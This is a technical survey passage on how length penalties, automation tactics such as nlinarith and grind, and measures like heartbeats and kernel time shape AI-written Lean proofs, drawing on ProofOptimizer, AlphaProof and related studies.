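To train ProofOptimizer, Gu and colleagues needed many proofs that could be improved. They took mathematics problems with written solutions, used a model to turn each solution into a Lean outline with gaps, and made each gap into a separate theorem, which gave them 518,000 theorems. They discarded the 41% that a fixed sequence of automation tactics could prove, and gave the rest to Goedel-Prover-V2, a prover with 32 billion parameters. It proved 145,000 of them, and its proofs averaged 334 tokens.

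Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by expert iteration, repeatedly training it on the best of its own output. In each round, the model wrote four rewrites of every proof, and Lean checked them. The model then trained on the shortest valid rewrite if it was at least 20% shorter than the proof it replaced. The next round started from the shortened proofs. One version of ProofOptimizer was trained for three rounds, and another for two rounds followed by reinforcement learning.

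For an original proof x and a valid rewrite y that is no longer than x, the printed reward is

R = (|y| − |x|) / |x|,

where |x| and |y| are lengths in tokens. Invalid or longer rewrites receive 0. As printed, halving a proof would earn −0.5, and the model would do better by failing. This must be a misprint, since Gu and colleagues call the quantity "relative shortening" and the model did learn to shorten proofs. With the sign reversed, it is the relative saving described earlier, with a floor of 0.

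The model wrote eight rewrites of each proof. Gu and colleagues calculated each rewrite's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its own, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four rewrites fail and the others remove 10%, 20%, 40% and 50% of the proof. The average reward is 0.15, so the failures have an advantage of −0.15, and the successful rewrites have advantages of −0.05, +0.05, +0.25 and +0.35. Training therefore makes the rewrite with the 10% cut less likely, even though it is valid and shorter than the original.

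Gu and colleagues tested the models on Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs of 194 miniF2F problems and 75 PutnamBench problems, after a simple program had removed tactics that did nothing. The table gives the average percentage by which the models then shortened these proofs, counting a failed rewrite as 0%.

| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
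|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for shortening | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Two rounds, then test-time reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

On PutnamBench, reinforcement learning raised the average saving on the model's first attempt from 6.9% to 14.9%, but the saving with the best of 32 attempts fell from 24.7% to 21.1%. On miniF2F, the advantage of 32 attempts over one shrank from about 25 percentage points to 7. Gu and colleagues think this happened because the model's attempts at a given proof had become more alike, so extra attempts added less.

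The length reward may not be responsible for this loss. Gu and colleagues describe the trade-off as a common problem in reinforcement learning, and He and colleagues found a similar one when they trained a prover with a plain pass/fail reward. To find out whether rewarding brevity makes it worse, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with each reward, and compare the variety of the proofs.

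Test-time reinforcement learning trains the model on the same proofs it has to shorten. This is a reasonable way to shorten a particular set of proofs, and it gave the best results on the first attempt. After this training, the model did almost no better with 32 attempts than with one. Its scores also don't indicate how well it would do on new proofs.

Training accounts for less of the saving when the model has many attempts. Before any training in shortening, the best of its 32 rewrites already removed 56.2% of the average miniF2F proof, compared with 72.3% after three rounds of expert iteration. Much of the saving comes from trying many rewrites and using Lean to reject the bad ones. Similarly, Bourigault found that an untrained model often made small edits to Lean proofs as well as a trained one when both had the same search and checking. The first-attempt gain on miniF2F, from 17.6% to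 63.6%, is harder to explain without training.

ProofOptimizer shows that a fairly small model can learn from a length reward to write much shorter valid proofs, without human examples of shortening. But the original proof is always available if shortening fails, so the experiment can't show how many theorems a prover would no longer prove if its reward favored short proofs.

### Training a prover on shortened proofs

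Developers can also influence proof length through the training data, without changing the reward. Gu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of training on shortened proofs. They used one set of proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, which averaged 147 tokens, and a second set with ProofOptimizer's shortened versions, which averaged 85. The training was ordinary imitation, without reinforcement learning.

If the 2% improvement on miniF2F means two percentage points on the 244 test problems, the model solved about five more problems. The improvement is still interesting, because the shortened training set had 42% less text.

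Training on the original proofs also caused occasional spikes in the model's error, which Gu and colleagues suspect came from batches with extremely long proofs. A lower learning rate reduced the spikes but did not improve accuracy on problems outside the training set, so the spikes probably don't explain the gap.

The result fits Lample and colleagues' finding that a prover improved when it trained only on the smallest proof of each theorem. In both cases the prover learned from short proofs and was never penalized for long ones. Neither experiment shows how a length penalty would affect a prover that is still searching for its first proof of a theorem.

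### Comparisons from 2026

No work on a 2026 prover appears to cleanly compare a pass/fail reward with the same reward plus a length penalty. The closest work either trains a model to rewrite proofs or rewards individual tactics for a different purpose.

In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite proofs with fewer tactics. They used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Some pairs contained two valid rewrites, and the better one was the one that improved the proof more. Others paired a valid improvement with a failure or a rewrite that improved the proof too little.

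This method does not require a set penalty per tactic, and it never ranks a failed attempt above a valid improvement. As in ProofOptimizer, though, the model starts with a finished proof. Ahuja and colleagues caution that their measures are only proxies, and that a better score does not establish that a library's maintainers would prefer the new proof.

Kim and Yun trained a prover and compared rewards, but their reward is based on errors. Every tactic in an accepted proof receives 1. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error receives −0.05, and each tactic from the error onward receives −0.1. They subtract the group's pass rate from each value and apply the result to the tactic's first token, in addition to the usual GRPO signal for the whole proof. The signal for a tactic does not depend on how many other tactics the proof contains, so the reward does not penalize length.

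With this reward, the prover STP-Lean reached 57.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, compared with 55.7% for pass/fail training. The standard deviations were 0.8 and 1 percentage points, larger than the 0.5 to 0.7 that Ji and colleagues list for other provers. A second prover improved from 55.3% to 56.3%. Average proof length stayed roughly the same whether Kim and Yun rewarded whole proofs, individual tactics or both.

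## Fewer tactics, heavier tactics

A per-tactic penalty is the same for a single rewrite as for a search through thousands of lemmas, so a prover can use fewer tactics while Lean does as much work as before, or more. It can do this by calling stronger automation, putting tactics inside a term, or joining several tactics into one command.

The last two methods don't change the argument at all. The earlier proof about moving a line down has three tactics: `intro t`, `rw [hf]` and `ring`. Either of these lines could replace all three:

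```lean
exact fun t => by rw [hf]; ring
intro t <;> rw [hf] <;> ring
```

In the first line, `exact` supplies a term that contains a small tactic proof after the word `by`. In the second line, `<;>` is a combinator, a symbol that runs the tactic after it on every goal left by the tactic before it. A program that counts only the outermost commands would count one tactic in each line.

Even an ordinary tactic can perform several steps. For example, *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), a study of dependencies within the library, records only one tactic, `rw`, for the proof of a basic law about products and quotients, although that `rw` rewrites with three lemmas.

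Counting every nested and joined tactic brings the count for both lines above back to three. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026), a comparison of human-written and AI-generated Lean libraries, counts nested steps. A per-token penalty also removes most of the benefit of nesting. Neither rule penalizes automation much, because a call to `simp_all` is one tactic and only a few characters long.

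### What the automation tactics do

`linarith` proves inequalities by contradiction. To prove x < z from x ≤ y and y < z, it assumes the opposite, z ≤ x, then looks for multiples of the inequalities that add up to something impossible. Here, adding all three gives x + y + z < x + y + z. To prove an equation, it proves an inequality in each direction, according to the mathlib3 documentation, which covers an earlier version of the library. The proof script doesn't show the multipliers or which hypotheses `linarith` used.

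`nlinarith` does the same after adding facts about products. As Aniva (2024) explained on the Lean community's chat forum, it adds t² ≥ 0 for every square t² in its input and multiplies the available comparisons in pairs. A user can supply further facts in brackets. The reader can't tell which products mattered, and choosing the right ones may be the main idea of the proof.

`omega` handles linear arithmetic with whole numbers, including division by fixed numbers and the remainders. For example, if n leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5, `omega` can introduce a new variable q, write n as 5q + 3, and deduce that 2n leaves remainder 1. It may also split a problem into cases, and neither the cases nor the new variables appear in the source. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) notes that Mathlib has recently switched to a newer tactic, `lia`, for the same job.

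`simp` repeatedly replaces expressions with simpler ones, using lemmas that library authors have marked for the purpose. `simp_all` does this to the goal and the hypotheses, using the hypotheses to simplify one another, until nothing changes. A reader doesn't see which lemmas it used. If it leaves a goal open, the reader has to run Lean to see that goal.

`aesop` searches for a proof using a collection of marked rules. It applies some rules whenever they fit and treats others as guesses, each with a percentage for how promising it is. The source code doesn't show the steps that worked, but the Lean community's guide *Automation* describes a variant, `aesop?`, that prints the proof it found.

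`grind`, released in August 2025, combines several of these methods. It assumes the opposite of the goal and keeps a growing list of facts, which the Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares to a shared whiteboard. One component groups expressions known to be equal. Another finds library theorems that match expressions on the list and adds their conclusions. Others solve equations, handle integer inequalities or split the problem into cases. Each component can use facts the others add, and `grind` stops when it reaches a contradiction.

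A single `grind` call can therefore hide library theorems, algebra and case splits. In *The grind Tactic* (2025), Lean's chief architect, de Moura, predicted that AI systems would adopt `grind` as a key tactic within months. He also mentioned that a user had asked for a tool to expand a `grind` proof into detailed steps.

Isabelle has similar tactics. `auto` combines simplification with a search that applies logical rules, and it works on every open goal. Like `simp_all`, it can change goals without proving them. `metis` takes a list of facts from the user, assumes the opposite of the goal, and combines the facts until it finds a contradiction. `smt` sends the goal and the listed facts to an outside solver, then rebuilds the solver's proof so that Isabelle's kernel can check it.

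Users rarely have to think of these calls themselves, because Sledgehammer finds them. Given a goal, it selects library facts that look relevant, often hundreds, and translates them for several outside provers. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer extracts the facts used in the proof, tries to reproduce the proof inside Isabelle, and prints a command the user can paste in, such as `by (metis add.commute order_trans)`. The command names the facts but doesn't show how they fit together, and it counts as one tactic however long the outside search took.

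### An olympiad proof in two tactics

Hubert and colleagues print AlphaProof's solution to problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem gives four positive numbers that add up to 1, with w ≥ x ≥ y ≥ z, and asks for a proof that

(w + 2x + 3y + 4z) · wʷxˣyʸzᶻ < 1.

With the variables and hypotheses renamed, AlphaProof's proof is:

```lean
have' key := Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted
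  (by linarith : 0 ≤ w) (by linarith : 0 ≤ x)
  (by linarith : 0 ≤ y) hz.le
  (by linarith : 0 ≤ w) (by linarith : 0 ≤ x)
nlinarith [key (hz.le.trans hyz) hz.le hsum,
  pow_three (w - x), pow_three (x - y),
  pow_three (y - z), pow_three (1 - w)]
```

The first command applies a library theorem, the weighted AM-GM inequality, which here gives wʷxˣyʸzᶻ ≤ w² + x² + y² + z². The theorem requires its inputs to be nonnegative, and the five `linarith` calls prove some of these conditions. The second command supplies the remaining conditions and uses `nlinarith` for the rest of the proof.

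The remaining step is to prove that (w + 2x + 3y + 4z)(w² + x² + y² + z²) < 1. A person could replace the 1 with (w + x + y + z)³ and compare the two sides one square at a time. For the w² term, for example, this requires w + 2x + 3y + 4z ≤ w + 3x + 3y + 3z, which is true because z ≤ x. AlphaProof's proof doesn't show where the order of the four numbers matters or how `nlinarith` combines the inequalities.

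Even the hints are obscure. `pow_three` only states that t³ = t · (t · t) for every number t. It is probably included because it contains the product t · t, which causes `nlinarith` to add the fact that (w − x)² ≥ 0 and the corresponding facts for the other three differences.

The same argument could begin by naming the three facts that `linarith` proves:

```lean
have hy : 0 ≤ y := by linarith
have hx : 0 ≤ x := by linarith
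have hw : 0 ≤ w := by linarith
```

Two more commands would apply the theorem and call `nlinarith`. (The final call would have three extra facts to consider, so it might need different hints.) Whether this version is longer or shorter depends on the counting rule:

| What is counted | AlphaProof's proof | Version with named facts |
|---|---|---|
| Outermost tactics | 2 | 5 |
| All tactics, including nested ones | 7 | 8 |
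| Calls to `linarith` and `nlinarith` | 6 | 4 |

In the printed proof, AlphaProof calls `linarith` five times to prove three facts, because a proof nested inside a term has no name and can't be reused. Its reward penalizes only tactics applied to a goal, so the nested calls add no penalty. This proof would have a return of −2, while a version with named facts would have −5.

### From 214 tokens to 11

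ProofOptimizer, the model that shortens finished proofs, provides an example in which the intermediate steps disappear altogether. The problem, `mathd_algebra_338` from miniF2F, gives three equations and asks for a proof that abc = −56:

- 3a + b + c = −3
- a + 3b + c = 9
- a + b + 3c = 19

Goedel-Prover-V2's proof has 214 tokens and follows a method taught in school. It subtracts the first equation from the second to get b = a + 6, and from the third to get c = a + 11. It substitutes both into the first equation to get a = −4, which gives b = 2 and c = 7, and then multiplies the three numbers.

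After repeated shortening, Gu and colleagues were left with 11 tokens. With a name added for the first fact, the proof is:

```lean
have ha : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

`linarith` can find a by multiplying the first equation by 4 and subtracting the other two, which leaves 10a = −40. `subst_vars` replaces a with −4 everywhere. `nlinarith` then has to prove that −4bc = −56, which it can do without stating the values of b and c. The remaining equations imply that b − 2 and c − 7 are both zero, so their product is zero. Expanding that product gives bc = 7b + 2c − 14, which equals 14.

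The original proof stated 11 intermediate facts, and only a = −4 remained. Of the ten removed, one repeated a hypothesis and another repeated the goal. The other eight were the two subtractions, their simplified results, the formulas for b and c in terms of a, and the values b = 2 and c = 7, which would probably be the most useful to someone checking the answer.

The shorter proof also has fewer automation calls, with two calls to `linarith` and `nlinarith` compared with the original's 11 to `linarith`, `norm_num` and `ring_nf`. But automation does more of the reasoning in the shorter proof, so the number of calls understates how much the proof relies on it. Gu and colleagues report that a significant number of miniF2F proofs shrink to one step, usually a single automation call.

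### When a call is clear enough

Spelling out every step doesn't always make a proof clearer. AlphaProof's olympiad proof establishes 0 ≤ y in two ways, first with `(by linarith : 0 ≤ y)` and then with `hz.le.trans hyz`, which combines 0 ≤ z and z ≤ y. The second contains no tactics and shows exactly which facts it uses, but the first is easier to read because it states the result. A textbook wouldn't prove this fact, since the problem says that all four numbers are positive.

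A one-word proof is easiest to justify when the tactic is a decision procedure, an algorithm that can settle every statement of a certain kind. `linarith` is nearly one for linear inequalities over the rational numbers, so a reader who sees it knows roughly why the claim is true. `omega` is similar for whole numbers, although it is not yet a complete decision procedure.

This defense is weaker for `simp_all`, `aesop` and `grind`. Their results depend on which lemmas the library's authors have marked, so readers learn little from the tactic's name about why a claim is true. The defense is weaker still when the automated step contains the main idea, as in the olympiad proof, where the `nlinarith` call hides most of the argument after the first inequality. The five `linarith` calls in that proof hide nothing that most readers would want to know.

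A prover can make an automated tactic more informative by limiting the facts it can use. `linarith only [h1, h2]` restricts the search to the goal and two named hypotheses, and `simp only` restricts simplification to the listed lemmas. These restrictions add tokens but leave the number of tactics unchanged, so a per-token penalty discourages them but a per-tactic penalty doesn't.

### Whether penalties cause the reliance on automation

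AlphaProof's proofs have the dense style that a penalty per tactic would encourage, but its search could produce that style without one. Hubert and colleagues list six sampled tactics as the basic setting for each goal. If the search had exactly six choices at every step, a two-tactic proof would be one of 36 possible sequences, and a seven-tactic proof would be one of 279,936. The search is therefore likely to find a proof with a few powerful tactics before a longer one.

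The training data and the limit on tactic length may also contribute. AlphaProof's fine-tuning used 300,000 examples from Mathlib, where compact terms like `hz.le.trans hyz` are common. It also limited each tactic to 64 tokens, which left little room for an explained argument. During the main reinforcement learning run, the Mathlib examples made up 10% of the training data. Most of the rest was AlphaProof's own output, so training could reinforce any odd habits.

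Some of these habits don't save any tactics, so the penalty doesn't explain them. In a proof about an integral from the 2016 Putnam competition, AlphaProof adds a case in which there are no real numbers, then has to rule it out. Elsewhere it wraps calls in unnecessary parentheses, as in `(by(((fun_prop))))`. A simpler explanation for both habits is that nothing in the training rewarded readable proofs.

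Gu and colleagues say Goedel-Prover-V2 was rewarded only for correctness. But one command in its proof of a 1993 Putnam problem chains `norm_num`, `linarith`, `simp_all`, `ring_nf`, `field_simp` and `nlinarith`. Most of them are preceded by `try`, which lets the proof continue if a tactic fails.

A pass/fail reward encourages this kind of hedging. Suppose three tactics each have an independent 40% chance of closing a goal. Trying all three succeeds 78% of the time. With a gated penalty of 0.01 per tactic, trying all three would still have a higher expected reward than trying one, about 0.76 versus 0.40. But a prover that learned which tactic works could get a higher reward by dropping the other two. A length penalty can therefore discourage redundant automation as well as encourage heavier calls.

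Models can learn to rely on automated tactics without reinforcement learning. *Alchemy* (2024) describes several models trained only to imitate proofs from LeanDojo, a dataset drawn from Mathlib. Together they proved 100 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, with proofs that averaged 1.38 steps and mostly used tactics such as `norm_num`, `linarith`, `omega` and `simp`. These are competition problems with a lot of calculation, which suits automation. Also, a model that can't write long proofs will mainly succeed on problems that have short ones.

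Automation also causes many failures. *FormalMATH* (2025), a benchmark that tested several Lean provers, reports automation misuse at rates of 43% to 78%, depending on the prover. A common mistake was to call `nlinarith` without first proving the intermediate facts it needed. A pass/fail reward already discourages calls that fail, so a prover still has some reason to write intermediate steps even if each one carries a small penalty.

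So provers can rely heavily on automation without a length penalty, but without a comparison of the same prover trained with and without one, it is unclear whether a penalty increases that reliance. ProofOptimizer's results make an increase plausible, because selecting for short proofs often led to a single automation call, though ProofOptimizer always had a valid proof to fall back on.

### Automation in large AI-written libraries

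Recent studies show that automation has become common in AI-written libraries, though they don't separate the systems by reward. Aryal compared 96 projects from OpenAI's public mathematics library with Mathlib. OpenAI's proofs called automation 21% of the time, and Mathlib's 4%. Steps generated by automation made up 32% of OpenAI's proof terms and 9% of Mathlib's. In a typical case, the proof states a small equation, proves it with `omega` and uses it once.

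Mathlib is unusually polished, so Aryal also examined two human research projects. Many of their proofs, like OpenAI's, closed goals by evaluating numbers. This pattern was unusually strong in 11.2% of the human projects' theorems, 8.4% of OpenAI's and 0.6% of Mathlib's. Integer arithmetic inside a chain of equations was more distinctive of OpenAI's library, at 6.3%, compared with 0.5% for the human projects and 0.7% for Mathlib. Differences in subject matter may explain some of these gaps.

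Asher and Pellegrino found that four AI-generated libraries averaged 6.8 to 15.8 tactic steps per declaration, including nested steps, while three human-written ones averaged 4.6 to 8.5. The AI-generated proofs also introduced 12 to 21 new intermediate facts per hundred steps, compared with 6 to 8 in the human-written libraries. So these systems more often break a proof into many small claims than reduce it to a single opaque call, although trivial claims proved by automation count the same as important ones.

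A proof's purpose also affects how many intermediate claims it contains. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review, has 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem. That is within the AI-generated libraries' range of 0.81 to 3.22 and far above the main library's 0.21.

Developers can also influence proof style through instructions. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a language model that translated a topology textbook under written rules against unrestricted automation. The result contains only 576 calls to `auto` and 100 to `metis`, but 8,879 to `blast`, a search tactic for logic and sets. It also has more than 16,000 `have` steps, because the rules required the model to name each intermediate result and pass it to the tactic that needed it.

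## Why a short proof can be expensive to check

A one-line Lean proof can take a few milliseconds to check or more than a minute, and a length penalty charges the same for both. Length is only one of four quantities that a developer might want to keep down:

- Source length is the size of the text that the prover writes.
- Elaboration work is everything Lean does to turn that text into a proof term, including searches that fail. Its usual units are seconds and heartbeats.
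- Term size is the number of nodes in the finished proof term. A node is one piece of an expression, such as a variable, the name of a lemma or the application of a function. The total depends heavily on whether a repeated part counts once or every time it occurs.
- Kernel time is how long the kernel takes to check the term.

Longer proofs tend to be larger on all four measures, but some short pieces of Lean are small on one and enormous on another:

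| Source text | Elaboration work | Term size | Kernel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nlinarith` with many hints | A long search | Only the facts that the final argument uses | Short |
| `interval_cases m <;> interval_cases n <;> simp_all` | A separate proof for each pair of values | Grows with the number of pairs | Grows with the number of pairs |
| `decide` | One evaluation | Tiny | The same evaluation again |
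| `native_decide` | Compiling and running a program | Tiny, plus a new axiom | Almost none |

In ordinary library mathematics, elaboration takes most of the checking time. In a talk on performance, Lean's developers (2024) attributed 4% of Mathlib's build time to the kernel and 45% to typeclass inference, an automatic search for background facts, such as that the real numbers form a field.

Kernel time also depends on which program does the checking. Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of checkers for Lean proof terms, counts the instructions each checker executes and converts them to time at a fixed rate, so results are comparable across computers. In the arena's *Test "mathlib"*, which covers all of Mathlib, the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes and the fastest alternative takes 63 seconds.

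### Searches and case splits

One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad was to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved it with one `nlinarith` call and 18 hints, which took Lean 5.6 seconds to check. Gu and colleagues report that ProofOptimizer kept six of the hints, and the checking time fell to 1.2 seconds.

`nlinarith` multiplies facts in pairs, including each fact with itself, so 18 hints make 171 products and six make 21. The proof term contains only the facts that the final argument uses, so the other products take time without making the term larger. A failed tactic inside `try` also takes time and adds nothing to the term.

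A case split can produce a large proof term from a short command. `interval_cases` finds the smallest and largest possible values of a whole-number variable and creates one case for each value in that range. The command is the same length for five cases as for five hundred, but the proof term needs a proof of every case.

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, give an example from a 2001 school competition. Four natural numbers have the product 8! and satisfy

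- ab + a + b = 524
- bc + b + c = 146
- cd + c + d = 104

The theorem is that a − d = 10. Lean compiles one proof of it, which is more than 130 lines long, more than 20 times faster than a short one. The short proof shows that b is at most 525, splits into a case for each value of b, and runs `simp_all` and `nlinarith` on the results. The long proof adds 1 to each equation and factors it, which gives (a + 1)(b + 1) = 525, (b + 1)(c + 1) = 147 and (c + 1)(d + 1) = 105. Since b + 1 divides both 525 and 147, it can only be 1, 3, 7 or 21.

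### Counting repeated parts once

Adding x to itself gives x + x, and adding that expression to itself gives (x + x) + (x + x). After 20 such doublings, the expression written out in full is a tree with more than two million nodes. It has only 21 distinct subexpressions, though, and Lean can store each one once and refer back to it wherever it recurs.

A proof term can be much larger when counted as a tree than when its shared parts are counted once. Paulino (2025) asked on the Lean community's chat forum about a theorem in Lean's standard library whose term has around 28 billion nodes when counted as a tree. Just counting them took 50 to 70 GB of memory, yet Lean checked the theorem in a second or two. Böving, another forum member, explained that the term has many shared parts and that the count had included them again each time they appeared.

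A checker also has to store the results of earlier checks to benefit from sharing. The arena's *Test "perf/repeated-subproblem"* makes checkers compare two trees that produce about a million pairs of nodes, of which only 20 are distinct. A checker that stores its results can do 20 comparisons instead of a million. The tree in *Test "perf/shared-subterm"* would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes if a checker expanded it, but the official kernel finishes in about 62 milliseconds.

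Tree size is therefore a poor basis for a penalty. Asher and Pellegrino count distinct nodes instead and find 22.1 per source token in Mathlib's proofs. The figure ranges from 11 to 98 across Mathlib's areas, so the same number of tokens can produce nine times as much proof term in one area as in another. The four AI-generated libraries they examined have 11.2 to 26.5 distinct nodes per token, about the same as the three human-written ones, which have 12.6 to 27.7.

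Another way to measure a proof is by its length after every lemma and definition is replaced with its contents, down to Lean's core. *Compression is all you need* (2026) compares this expanded length with the number of source tokens. It counts source tokens rather than references inside the proof term because reference counts reflect automation more than mathematical content. By Asher and Pellegrino's version of the measure, each token in Mathlib stands for about 2⁷³ basic elements. The kernel avoids almost all the work of checking the expanded proof, because it checks each lemma once and later proofs can cite it.

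### Making the kernel do the work

Some proof terms are small because they leave a calculation for the kernel to carry out. Here is a simple case:

```lean
theorem squares_mod_four : ∀ n : ℕ, n < 20 → n * n % 4 < 2 := by
  decide
```

The theorem is that the square of any number below 20 leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4. Lean has a procedure that tests the 20 numbers one at a time. The term that `decide` builds contains a reference to this procedure and a claim that it returns "true", but no argument about any particular number, so the kernel has to run the procedure to check the claim. Changing 20 to 2,000 adds two characters to the source and leaves the term about the same size, but the kernel has to test a hundred times as many numbers.

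By default, Lean's `decide` tactic runs its decision procedure twice, once during elaboration and once in the kernel. The variant `decide +kernel` skips the first run, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference.

In Lean, evaluation during elaboration can be much slower than running compiled code, and evaluation in the kernel is slower still, according to *Compiled code is not the only way Lean evaluates*, part of the manual for lean-bench, a tool that times compiled Lean programs.

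`ring` avoids most of this work by doing its algebra during elaboration and writing out a derivation. `grind` sometimes makes the kernel calculate, for example by converting two polynomials to a compact form and having the kernel compare them. The arena's *Test "perf/grind-ring-5"* comes from a single `grind` test in Lean's own test suite. Its term is large and needs a lot of calculation, and the official kernel takes 2.2 seconds to check it.

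File size is a poor guide to how long such checks take. In another of the arena's tests, `grind-field-kernel-cancel`, the official kernel takes 25.8 seconds to check a 2.3 MB file. It checks `Init`, a basic part of Lean's library, in 66.9 seconds, although that file is 144 times larger.

### Replacing the kernel's calculation with compiled code

`native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, moves the slow calculation out of the kernel. According to Lean's documentation, Lean compiles the procedure, runs it and, if the answer is "true", adds that answer as an axiom, which is a statement the kernel accepts without proof. The kernel then only has to check that the theorem follows from the axiom, which takes almost no time.

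This means trusting much more software. If a compiler bug makes the program return "true" when the correct answer is "false", the kernel won't detect the error. Library authors can also attach a faster, separately written version to a definition. The compiled program runs the fast version, while the kernel uses the original definition. If the two give different results, someone could exploit the difference to prove a false statement.

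Anyone can detect the dependence with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The sign of native evaluation changed in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced the change with an example that uses `bv_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code in the same way:

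| Version of Lean | Axioms listed besides the three standard ones |
|---|---|
| Up to 4.28 | `Lean.ofReduceBool`, `Lean.trustCompiler` |
| From 4.29 | `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` |

The old axioms express general trust in the compiler. The new system adds a separate axiom for each calculation, with `_native` and the tactic's name in it. Lean's developers removed the old mechanism in version 4.35.

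`native_decide` is a single tactic that produces a tiny term and takes almost no kernel time, so penalizing tactic count, term size or kernel time encourages a prover to use it. A training system that rejects only proofs with the old axiom names would start accepting `native_decide` proofs after an upgrade to Lean 4.29. Accepting only the three standard axioms would exclude them in every version.

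The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation inside well-tested tactics such as `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy, because the extra code is fixed and experts have examined it. But independent checkers can't repeat the calculation without Lean's compiler, and Mathlib doesn't allow `native_decide`, as Moreira-Rosa (2025) noted in *About native_decide*.

### What shortening did to running time

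Gu and colleagues timed proofs before and after repeated shortening by ProofOptimizer, leaving out the time to load libraries. Most became faster:

| | PutnamBench | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs tested | 75 | 194 |
| More than 10% faster | 50 | 114 |
| More than 50% faster | 22 | 56 |

Here, 50% faster means the original took 1.5 times as long. Slow proofs tended to speed up the most, and two of Seed-Prover's olympiad proofs became 25% and 81% faster.

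The usual reason is that the original proof did unnecessary work. The miniF2F problem `mathd_numbertheory_765` is to prove that if x is a negative integer and 24x leaves remainder 15 when divided by 1,199, then x is at most −449. Goedel-Prover-V2's proof tests every integer from −448 to −1 and takes 2.5 seconds to check. ProofOptimizer replaced it with one call to `omega`, which takes 0.5 seconds. Goedel-Prover-V2 had not found that one-word proof in 64 attempts.

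A few proofs became much slower. In `aime_1984_p1`, each term of a sequence is 1 more than the one before, and terms 1 to 98 add up to 137. The goal is to prove that the even-numbered terms among these add up to 93. Goedel-Prover-V2's proof first shows that u(n) = u(0) + n. The full sum is then 98u(0) + 4,851 and the even-numbered sum is 49u(0) + 2,450, so the rest is a short calculation. Lean checks this proof in 0.9 seconds.

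ProofOptimizer's version has two tactics:

```lean
simp_all [Finset.sum_range_succ]
linarith
```

The lemma `Finset.sum_range_succ` splits the last term off a sum. `simp_all` applies it repeatedly to expand sums of 98 and 49 terms, and can also rewrite each term using the one before. `linarith` then runs on the result. The general formula for u(n), which made the original calculation short, never appears. The new proof takes 10.8 seconds, and Gu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the large proof terms that the expansion creates.

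In `mathd_numbertheory_711`, removing a single command made the proof slower to check. The problem is to prove that m + n is at least 72, where m and n are positive whole numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and least common multiple is 112. Both proofs multiply 8 by 112 to get mn = 896, then suppose that m + n is less than 72, so neither number can exceed 71.

The original proof splits into 71 cases, one for each value of m, and runs `try omega` on each. This closes 69 of them. When m = 3, for example, 3n = 896 has no whole-number solution, and when m = 16, n would have to be 56, which makes the sum too large. The only values of m left are 28 and 32, because 28 × 32 = 896 and 28 + 32 = 60. To rule these out, the proof has to use the fact that their greatest common divisor is 4, not 8. It does this by trying all 71 values of n for each remaining m, for a total of 142 pairs.

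The shortened proof omits `try omega` and goes through every value of n for every value of m, about 5,000 pairs in all. The checking time rises from 4.9 seconds to 74.6. Under the 15-second timeout that Kim and Yun used in training, this valid proof would have counted as a failure.

Lu and colleagues later timed ProofOptimizer's published proofs themselves, compiling each one five times. On miniF2F, shortening saved an average of 0.97 seconds per proof, but the average percentage change was a 12.9% increase in time. The two averages point in opposite directions because a proof's checking time can fall by at most 100% but can rise by more than 1,000%. By Gu and colleagues' timings, `aime_1984_p1` and `mathd_numbertheory_711` alone raise the average percentage change over 194 proofs by 13 percentage points. On PutnamBench, shortening saved an average of 21.1% and 8.2 seconds per proof.

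Lu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a proof's length and its compilation time, which they attribute to short tactics that require a lot of computation. Gu and colleagues describe length and heartbeats as generally correlated. These findings are compatible, since shorter proofs may usually take less computation to check even if length is a poor predictor for any particular proof.

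### Selecting for heartbeats

Gu and colleagues then repeated the miniF2F and PutnamBench experiments, but kept the valid rewrite with the fewest heartbeats instead of the fewest tokens. They used the same model and the same number of attempts over eight rounds.

| | Fewest tokens | Fewest heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F proofs more than 10% faster | 114 of 194 | 138 of 194 |
| miniF2F proofs more than 50% faster | 56 of 194 | 81 of 194 |
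| Average reduction in length, miniF2F | 87.9% | 81.3% |
| Average final length, miniF2F | 75 tokens | 96 tokens |
| Average reduction in length, PutnamBench | 57.2% | 49.2% |
| Average final length, PutnamBench | 811 tokens | 904 tokens |

The slow outliers on miniF2F disappeared, and no proof there took noticeably longer than its original. The selection rule makes this likely, because it can keep the original proof if every rewrite needs more heartbeats. The average number of heartbeats fell from 36,300 to 10,400 on miniF2F and from 221,000 to 111,000 on PutnamBench.

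Selecting for speed added only 21 tokens to the average miniF2F proof, so most of the shortening evidently didn't depend on slow tactics. But Lu and colleagues point out that the model was still trained to propose short rewrites, and speed only affected which ones were selected. A model trained to reduce heartbeats might find faster proofs that this one rarely suggests.

### Choosing a measure

Source length is the most relevant of the four quantities for someone who wants to read a proof, but a shorter proof can explain less. The two-line version of the sequence problem is quick to read but omits the formula that explains the answer.

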